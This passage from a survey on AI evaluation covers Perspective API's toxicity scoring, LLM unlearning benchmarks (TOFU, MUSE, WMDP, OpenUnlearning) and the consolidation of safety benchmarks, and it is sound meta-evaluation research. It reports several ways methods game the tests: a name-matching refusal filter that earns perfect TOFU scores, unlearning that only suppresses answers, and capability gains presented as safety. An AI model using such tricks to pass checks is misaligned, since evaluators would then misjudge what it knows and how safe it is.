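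Small gains are the least reliable. If two models agree on 85 per cent of 10,000 items, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a lead of less than 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 items, the same is true of a lead of less than about 1.7 points. Tuning on the test data can add a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 and more than a point on a small language test, which can put a team ahead of an equally good rival.

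The choice of questions can also affect how near-tied models rank. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that certain questions consistently favoured certain families of models, and that the pattern held in a separate group of models. This doesn't always affect the ranking. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, showed the pattern, but near-tied models didn't change places more often than expected.

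## Perspective API: a toxicity score that became the standard

The standard score for toxic language comes from Perspective API, a program launched in 2017 that runs on Google's servers. Google could change it without telling anyone and will switch it off on 31 December 2026. BLEU, by contrast, is a formula that anyone can still compute as IBM did in 2002. Because Perspective API can be followed from launch to closure, it is the most complete example so far of researchers settling on one measure of safety.

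### What the score means

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. A website sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The scores come from a neural network trained on online comments that people had rated.

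A comment that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6. The network is just more confident that people would call it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, add that Jigsaw fitted the scores to a collection of comments of which half were toxic. Toxicity is much rarer in ordinary text. Suppose the score $s$ is a correct probability for the balanced collection, and a share $\pi$ of the comments on some website are toxic. If the comments are otherwise similar, the probability on that website is

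$$\Pr(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 2 per cent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 has about a 16 per cent chance of being toxic. One that scores 0.5 has a 2 per cent chance, the same as a comment picked at random. A moderator who reads every flagged comment can tolerate false alarms, but a researcher who counts the comments above 0.5 may greatly overestimate how many are toxic.

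### How researchers came to depend on it

Publishers adopted the tool first. According to the news site OODA Loop, the *New York Times* announced in June 2017 that Perspective would let it open comments on most of its articles. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

Researchers had good reasons to adopt Perspective. It was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document such services and published studies of its biases. Hartmann and colleagues, who are very critical of the tool, report that it beat academic hate speech models in real-world tests, though it still performed poorly.

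*REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective both to choose the test items for a language model benchmark and to grade the answers. The researchers scored sentences from the web with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues the first half 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. One of the benchmark's two metrics is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Three of the researchers also judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2 by hand. They agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of the web documents and 80 per cent of the GPT-2 texts.

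With 25 attempts per prompt, even rare scoring mistakes matter. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless continuations, and the mistakes were independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still fail on $1-0.98^{25}$, or about 40 per cent, of the prompts. The 2 per cent is hypothetical, but GPT-2's published result on non-toxic prompts was only slightly worse, at 48 per cent.

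Two years later, Stanford included Perspective in HELM, its broad evaluation suite. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), HELM's developers chose it over newer, potentially better detectors because researchers had already studied Perspective's limitations, while the newer tools were largely unproven. That was reasonable, but it favours whichever tool came first, much as BLEU's long record of validation helped keep it in use despite newer metrics. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) adopted Perspective's definition for both toxicity and incivility "given its extensive use in past studies".

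Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and followed citations to find 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| What the researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluated language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtered training data | 29 |
| Criticised the tool itself | 18 |

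In 140 of these papers, researchers relied on the score to evaluate models, study society or filter data. The real total is probably higher, because the team couldn't obtain 57 papers that might have qualified. The categories are approximate. One person assigned them, and when a language model was used as a check, its labels matched 80 per cent of the time.

### Retraining without notice

Users couldn't choose which version of Perspective scored their text, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old texts through the tool again. By February 2023 the number of RealToxicityPrompts items that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had stopped being toxic and 232 had become toxic. (The paper gives the net fall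 as 49 per cent, and later work repeats that figure, but these counts give 46.)

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts with obvious swearing went from low scores to high ones. Jigsaw was right to retrain the network, but papers went on comparing old scores with new ones.

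HELM did the same. It has each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and reports the fraction of continuations that Perspective calls toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. With the least toxic model ranked first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its result stayed at 0.096. The least toxic models hardly moved.

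Research on making models less toxic had a similar problem. The late-2022 paper on UDDIA, one such method, had compared it with rival methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. After rescoring, UDDIA's result on one of the benchmark's metrics fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, and it compared less well with its rivals. Translation researchers can recompute an old BLEU score exactly from saved translations, but toxicity researchers could only rescore everything with the current version of Perspective. Comparisons were safe if a team scored all the texts at about the same time.

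### What the score measured

The people who rated Jigsaw's training comments used a broader definition of toxicity than the public one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the raters' instructions accepted either. The comment "That referee is a bloody idiot, see you all next week" is rude, but few football fans would leave a discussion over it, so it counts as toxic only under the raters' instructions. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. In a field experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

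The mismatch grew when researchers used the score to measure something else. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied what they called a validated classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found a 23 per cent rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this among the studies that used Perspective's toxicity score for a different concept without acknowledging the gap. They also report that Bryan Gervais and two colleagues compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility in 2025, using

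$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged tweets that people also called uncivil, and $R$ is the share of uncivil tweets that Perspective flagged. The best $F_1$ at any threshold was 0.33, which a tool would get if both shares were a third. For comparison, flagging every single tweet would also score 0.33 if a fifth of them were uncivil.

This doesn't refute the rise in incivility. Errors on single tweets may cancel out in a large average, as BLEU's inventors argued for sentences, but only if the tool makes the same kinds of error throughout the decade. If politicians had replaced polite insults with swear words, the score might have risen without any increase in hostility. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) had already shown that averages could fail, because Perspective couldn't reliably distinguish three American news programmes that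 people found significantly different in civility. However, a version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) reports an increase using GPT-4.1 instead of Perspective, and gives the exact model snapshot and the date of the run.

Some of Perspective's errors affected particular groups. Jigsaw's researchers reported in 2018 that an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and the company later ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Later studies found that Perspective also overrated the toxicity of African-American English and of German. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw didn't document who the raters were, so outsiders could measure these differences but couldn't establish what caused them.

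### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Some developers removed text that Perspective rated as toxic from their training data, then used Perspective to measure how toxic the resulting model was. The tool's mistakes can therefore improve the model's score.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 web documents contains 900 ordinary harmless ones, which Perspective gives low scores. Another 40 are harmless stories about gay people's lives, which it wrongly rates toxic. It correctly flags 30 documents full of crude abuse and misses 30 that express hatred in polite language. One team filters the collection with Perspective, and another pays careful readers to do it. Each team then trains a model on the documents it kept, and the model produces each kind of text in the same proportion as in its training data.

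| | Filtered with Perspective | Filtered by careful readers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents left | 900 | 940 |
| Politely hateful documents left | 30 | 0 |
| Model's output that Perspective calls toxic | 0% | 4.3% |
| Model's output that is hateful | 3.2% | 0% |

Perspective gives the first model a perfect score and ranks the second below it, because it penalizes the stories about gay people that the second team kept but not the polite hatred that the first team kept. A detector with different faults, or a few human readers, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

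Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested such a loop at DeepMind. They trained a language model on web text filtered with Perspective, which they chose because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". Their strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44 to 17 per cent.

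Human raters also found the models less toxic on average after such measures, so the gain was partly real. But once Welbl and colleagues had applied the strongest measures, the raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. The models also became worse at modelling text by and about marginalised groups. In the 2020 paper introducing RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues had warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

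Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop amplified Perspective's errors across the development of language models. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly qualitative, and they don't estimate how much the loop changed the models people use. Pombal and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that the effect could be modest, because filtering data with a metric distorted the results less than choosing outputs with it.

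### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with switching to another tool. Researchers who already had access kept using Perspective. In May, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) published a study that used it to score posts from the 2024 American election.

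Jigsaw had already replaced the versions behind many older papers by retraining the network, so nobody can check a score from 2020 by running the tool again. The closure also removes the fallback that Pozzobon and colleagues used, rescoring every text with the current version. From January, researchers can't give a new language model a toxicity score comparable with the published ones or add another year of tweets to an existing political science series.

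Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to see how closely a new tool agrees with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score new texts. Because Perspective reported no version number, the archive can record when each score was requested but not which version produced it. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and rating guidelines, and they set out ten requirements for a successor.

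The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its default model name refers to the "latest" version, which the company can change. Toxicity researchers have to stop using Perspective by a fixed date without an agreed successor, whereas translation researchers could report BLEU and COMET side by side for years.

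## How unlearning research is settling on a few benchmarks

Research on LLM unlearning (removing chosen data or knowledge from a trained model) is only now settling on a standard measure, while toxicity research is losing its own. Developers may need to remove material because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data, copyright holders have sued over the use of their work, and some of the information in models could help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted material would remove its influence, but costs far too much to do for every request.

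Researchers instead adjust the finished model. They choose a *forget set*, the material the model should lose, and a *retain set*, the material it should keep. Most methods then train the model a little further to minimise

$$\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_f$ penalises signs of knowledge about the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ penalises damage on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In a simple method called GradDiff, $\ell_f$ is the usual training error with a minus sign, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. RMU pushes the model's internal signals for such text towards a random pattern. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know".

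Ideally, the model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Researchers can check this by comparing it with a *retrained reference*, another model trained without that material.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, consists of 4,000 generated question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. The task is to take a model trained on all the pairs and make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. The training takes little compute, so anyone can also train a reference model on only the remaining authors.

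TOFU's main measure depends on how strongly a model prefers a right answer to a similar wrong one. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a paper on a toolkit that combines the three benchmarks, use a slightly modified version of this *truth ratio*:

$$T=\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right})+p(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the right answer is that an invented author's father was a baker, and the wrong one is that he was a florist. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 has a truth ratio of 0.75. A model that was never trained on the author should average near 0.5. TOFU uses a standard statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained reference. The unlearned model scores well if the test finds no significant difference, so a model that avoids the right answers more than the reference does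 scores lower.

MUSE tests methods for making a model forget news articles or books. It checks whether the model still recites the text, answers questions about it, or reveals that the text was in its training data. It also checks whether the model remains useful and whether the method can handle large or repeated requests. According to *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), MUSE's privacy test compares the model with a reference model retrained without the text. For recitation and questions, MUSE treats a lower ROUGE score as better, even though a model that never saw the text could still get some of the words right.

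WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. After unlearning, a model should score at about chance on these questions and as well as before on ordinary exam questions. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because it tests whether a capability has been removed and doesn't identify the training data behind it.

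| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main test | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Preference for right answers over wrong ones | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Recitation, questions, traces of training | For the privacy test |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy | No |

### How concentrated the field is

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in an online reading list. In 82 per cent of them, researchers tested methods with separate questions about the forget and retain sets. Almost half of the papers used one of five benchmarks, and 31 per cent used TOFU or WMDP. Papers that used one of the five had received more than 80 per cent of all citations to papers in the survey. (These are citations of the papers that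 ran the tests, and a few famous papers could account for many of them.)

Unlearning research is still much less concentrated in its choice of evaluations than machine translation was in the 2010s, when nearly every paper reported BLEU. But it reached its current level of concentration within about a year of TOFU's release.

The papers that introduced these benchmarks warned against relying on them too much. The WMDP paper cautions that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP. Who's Harry Potter, which introduced a benchmark in 2023 about forgetting the novels, acknowledges that unusual prompts might bring out knowledge its tests missed. Thaker and colleagues found that most later papers cited the benchmarks uncritically as measures of success. They also blame the warnings, which are too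 vague for a reader to tell what a good score does show.

### Simple changes that break the results

Thaker and colleagues then changed the tests in ways that any ordinary user might, without trying to trick the models.

A filter written for TOFU leaves the model unchanged. It looks for the full name of a forget-set author in the question or answer, and if it finds one, it replies "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." The filter scored a perfect 1.0 when the task was to forget 1 or 5 per cent of the authors, and 0.997 for 10 per cent, because one question and answer gave only a surname. The model still answered every question about the other authors correctly. The filter works because nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, which real questions often won't.

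This filter would fail TOFU's official comparison with a retrained model, because it refuses to answer, while a model that had never seen the fictitious authors would make up an answer. It succeeds only on the simpler accuracy scores. But Yoon, Jun and No report that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting.

Thaker and colleagues also joined pairs of TOFU questions. One pair asked for the names of a forgotten author born in Astana and a retained author born in Accra. The retrained reference model gave a wrong answer about the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer at all. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and garbles them before they reach the model, let the whole question through, and the model named both authors. Both methods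 had done well on questions about retained authors alone. Joining the questions hardly affected plain gradient ascent, which had looked weaker on the original test.

One study of WMDP replaced one wrong option in the exam questions that a model should still answer after unlearning with "SARS-CoV-2", which appears often in the material to be forgotten. The right answer was still available, and the original model generally did better on the changed questions than on the originals. But the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 per cent, which seems to mean percentage points, since the model ended up close to guessing. A version of RMU designed to be more robust did even worse.

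ECO did well on WMDP because its classifier had learned to sort questions by the introduction that the testing software adds to each one. The introduction names the question's subject, and the names of the ordinary subjects often contained the word "college", as in "college biology". Without the introduction, the classifier was right only 37 per cent of the time, worse than flipping a coin.

The problem in these cases is mostly construct validity. New questions of the same kind would contain the same full names and introductions, so the methods would still appear to work. Thaker and colleagues tested only a few methods, and newer ones may do better.

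### One toolkit for three benchmarks

Dorna and colleagues think fragmentation is a large part of the problem. Researchers had introduced RMU only for WMDP, and NPO, another popular method, had one formula for TOFU and a different one for MUSE. TOFU also lacked MUSE's privacy tests. So readers couldn't tell whether a method was better or had just been given an easier test. Metric learning had a similar problem before Musgrave and colleagues retrained everything under equal conditions.

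The OpenUnlearning toolkit, released in March 2025, combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP with nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and three kinds of stress test. Researchers can run a new method on all three benchmarks after writing one piece of code and a settings file. An experiment on the smallest TOFU model takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The code pages for TOFU and MUSE now direct users to the toolkit, and people had downloaded its models more than 20,000 times by the time of the toolkit's paper. Three of the toolkit's creators had also worked on TOFU.

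Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 trained models. They know what data each model was trained on and how they altered it afterward, so they could use the models to test the metrics.

### Testing the metrics

They judged each metric on *faithfulness* and *robustness*. A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\Pr\big(m(\text{model with the knowledge})>m(\text{model without it})\big)$$

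Here $m$ is the metric's score, and each model is picked at random from its group. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models of each kind. The models with the knowledge had learned about the forget-set authors from the original questions, paraphrases or biographies. Some of the models without it had learned wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities, so a metric couldn't succeed just by detecting the style of the training text.

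Robustness tests whether a metric's verdict of "forgotten" still holds after someone changes the model. In a *relearning* test, the unlearned model and the retrained reference get the same brief extra training on the forget set. If the knowledge is really gone, both should pick it up at about the same speed. The relearning score is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right)$$

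so a metric gets 0.5 if the unlearned model's score rises by 0.4 and the reference's by 0.2.

The other change is *quantization*, storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This adds no knowledge, so if a metric shows more knowledge afterwards, it probably missed some before. The score is the metric's value before quantization divided by its value after, again with a maximum of 1. (The paper's notation seems to swap before and after, which would reward the jumps that the test should catch.) Dorna and colleagues had about 400 unlearned models for these tests, but left out any that had lost more than a fifth of their general ability or whose score on the metric being tested didn't indicate forgetting.

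The best metric was Extraction Strength, which measures how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes it word for word. If a model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer, its Extraction Strength is $1-3/10=0.7$. The metric scored 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.95 for quantization and 0.68 for relearning. Dorna and colleagues combine these with harmonic means, which stay low if any part is low:

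$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{2\times0.95\times0.68}{0.95+0.68}\approx0.79$$

$$\text{Overall}=\frac{2\times0.92\times0.79}{0.92+0.79}\approx0.85$$

An ordinary average would give too high a score to a metric that always returned the same number, because such a metric would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

| Metric | What it looks at | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
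| Extraction Strength | How much of the answer the model needs before completing it | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | **0.85** |
| Exact Memorization | Share of words predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | Preference for right answers over wrong ones | **0.95** | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | **0.98** | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, reworded test | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
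| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib | Membership inference | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that encourages an answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| MinK | Membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | Membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
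| MinK++ | Membership inference | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Membership inference uses a model's confidence on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. Three of the four membership inference metrics separated the two groups of models very well, but their results often changed after quantization. This is a problem for MUSE, whose privacy test uses membership inference. Only Paraphrased Probability was less faithful than ROUGE, partly because a model can match the wording of an answer without encoding the fact in it.

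The exact order of the metrics is less meaningful than it looks in the table. On faithfulness alone, Truth Ratio comes first and Extraction Strength ties for fourth. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap between those two metrics could easily be due to chance. All the results also come from one small, billion-parameter model and one task, forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU's authors.

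A later study suggests that this ranking of metrics may not hold elsewhere. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar toolkit for models that handle images as well as text, and repeated the metric tests with a larger model and a different benchmark. Of the 13 metrics they compared, which did not include Extraction Strength, BLEU came first with an overall score of 0.95 and a version of ROUGE came second. Truth Ratio's faithfulness fell to 0.81. BLEU and ROUGE both measure word overlap, which may suit the short factual answers in some tests, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why the order changed.

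### Which method wins

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, making 27 attempts to find good settings for each. They followed the scoring procedure of a 2025 shared task and ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. They also ranked the methods without the privacy score.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | All three | Without privacy |
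|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | **0.53** | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | **0.87** |

Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves GradDiff from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. In this second ranking, six of the eight methods score higher than the retrained reference, the model they are meant to imitate, because they forget more than a model that was never trained on the material. (The paper gives the reference's score as 0.58 in both rankings, but its formula gives 0.47 for the second.) Unusually poor performance on certain texts can also reveal that someone tried to remove them, which is why GradDiff's privacy score is so low.

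*Open-MMUnlearning* has the same problem. Chen and colleagues averaged scores for forgetting, usefulness and robustness. On that average, three of their ten methods beat the reference, and the original model, with nothing unlearned, beat three of the other methods. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the same data they used for the reported scores. This could determine the ranking, since the top three scores differ by less than 0.01.

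### Do the tests detect forgetting?

Some critics think the tests underestimate unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, three of whom helped create TOFU, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that a test can teach a model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They took a model released before TOFU existed, trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though it had never seen anything about those others. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model that improves after extra training may therefore have learned these patterns instead of recovering old knowledge. OpenUnlearning's relearning test partly accounts for this by giving the retrained reference model the same training, but many other tests don't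 include this comparison.

Carefully optimised prompts may have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues calculate that one published 100-token prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 would be enough to encode the WMDP biology answers that the model got right with its help. This only shows that the prompt had room for the answers. Its makers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it probably didn't contain the answers to the rest, though it could have contained useful hints.

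Scores also depend on the format of the questions. With this kind of prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results in several formats.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference in February, found that multiple-choice scores can hide serious damage to a model. It tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP with both multiple-choice and open questions. In one example, models unlearned with NPO and RMU both changed a correct B to a wrong D, which looks like the same degree of forgetting. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model produced a sentence that made no sense. The NPO model also kept about as much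 multiple-choice ability in other subjects as the RMU model, but was much worse at following written instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

Fan and colleagues also found that the effects of quantization could vary greatly between benchmarks. After strong quantization, the NPO model's score for knowledge of the forgotten books in MUSE rose from 2 to 30 out of 100, but its accuracy on WMDP stayed at 28 per cent. Researchers who tested quantization on only one of these benchmarks could easily have reached the wrong general conclusion.

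Another objection is that these benchmarks check only a model's answer, while companies increasingly use models as agents that search files and call other programs. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made up personal details for 5,000 people and put them in the model's weights, its prompt, or a database it could search. They then looked for those details in everything the agent produced or retrieved, including its reasoning and search results. In one case, a method removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date still appeared in the database result.

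When the details were in the prompt or the database, the agent leaked them on 22 to 86 per cent of questions, while tests like TOFU's and MUSE's found no leakage. That comparison is a little unfair, since those benchmarks are only meant to test what is in the weights, and the obvious way to remove a database record is to delete it. More worryingly, none of 20 published methods for removing details from the weights demonstrably did so. Some appeared to succeed because they had damaged the agent so badly that it couldn't finish its task. The best method also changed with the underlying model, so a leaderboard based on one model may not apply to others. Yu and colleagues used OpenUnlearning's code for many of these methods, which shows that a common toolkit can help critics as well as developers.

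Yoon, Jun and No object to the word "unlearning" itself. They would reserve it for methods that try to match the retrained reference within some tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{Dist}(\text{unlearned model},\ \text{retrained reference})\le\tau$$

On this definition, WMDP measures suppression. To show why that matters, Yoon, Jun and No imagine a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to answer those exact problems, it passes a typical forgetting test, but it may still be better at mathematics because it was trained on the solutions. Yoon, Jun and No accept that suppression is often enough for a product that only needs to stop users from seeing something, and that nobody can retrain the largest models for every test. When retraining isn't possible, they want researchers to state what they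 used as a reference instead of a retrained model, or to call the result something other than unlearning.

### What is repeating from machine translation

In both machine translation and unlearning, an easy test became popular while researchers dropped the more demanding comparison needed to interpret its scores. Most translation papers came to report BLEU without human ratings, and some unlearning papers already use TOFU without its retrained reference. OpenUnlearning plays a similar role to SacreBLEU, but it arrived about a year after TOFU, whereas SacreBLEU arrived 16 years after BLEU.

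The biggest difference is how soon meta-evaluation began. BLEU's original validation was tiny, and WMT's regular comparisons of rival metrics came several years later. Unlearning researchers had tested a dozen metrics on hundreds of models by 2025, before any one metric was as dominant as BLEU. They can also train a model that has certainly never seen a particular invented author, an advantage over translation researchers, who must rely on human judges who often disagree. But this works best for small models and artificial knowledge, so it provides less evidence about removing a real person's data from a large commercial model.

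Evaluating metrics early doesn't prevent developers from overfitting to them. The results of WMT's metric tests depended on which systems took part. OpenUnlearning's depend on models made with eight existing methods, so a metric that works on those models may fail once developers tune to it. The ranking of methods already shows signs of this. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by its scores for forgetting and usefulness, then used the same scores in the final ranking. They kept the privacy metrics out of the tuning because those require a retrained reference model, which a developer usually won't have. GradDiff scored 0.97 on the forgetting metrics used to tune it, but only 0.003 on the privacy metrics.

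## What this record predicts for AI safety evaluation

Unlearning researchers already rely heavily on a few benchmarks. Researchers who test language models for bias, harmful advice, cheating or dangerous skills have about two hundred to choose from, so it's less obvious that safety evaluation as a whole is settling on a standard.

### How far safety evaluation has consolidated

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and puts only seven in its "popular" tier, which is for benchmarks that are highly cited or clearly established as community standards. Of the 195, 137 have stale code repositories and 165 test only English. Benchmarks also use the same metric name for different measures. A "safety score" can mean how strictly a model avoids leaking forbidden information, how safe its answers are for particular users, or how safe its medical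 answers are.

Having seven popular safety benchmarks doesn't rule out a standard. Translation research also had plenty of rival metrics, yet nearly every paper reported BLEU. Solanke doesn't count how many papers use each safety benchmark, so the seven could be optional or close to compulsory.

The signs are clearer in bias testing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only bias result in recent commercial model releases is often the accuracy score on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes.

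Safety benchmarks have also become similar in method. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. They found that 170 test only for known risks that the developers defined in advance, and 166 rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those include a principled justification for their scale.

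Published benchmarks may matter less to companies than to researchers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said they evaluated their products with internal tests, user logs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) rather than published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Another had planned to, but never found out whether anyone was using it. These interviews are weak evidence about the industry because there were only five participants, recruited mostly through the interviewers' contacts.

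Public trackers are another way for a standard to emerge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs the models itself and keeps the test items private. This arrangement is closer to NIST's outside scoring of speech recognisers than to a dataset that every author downloads, although Gray Swan has no research budget it could use to make people care about the results.

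### Safetywashing

A popular safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they took three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
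2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

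The last step uses Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
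|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
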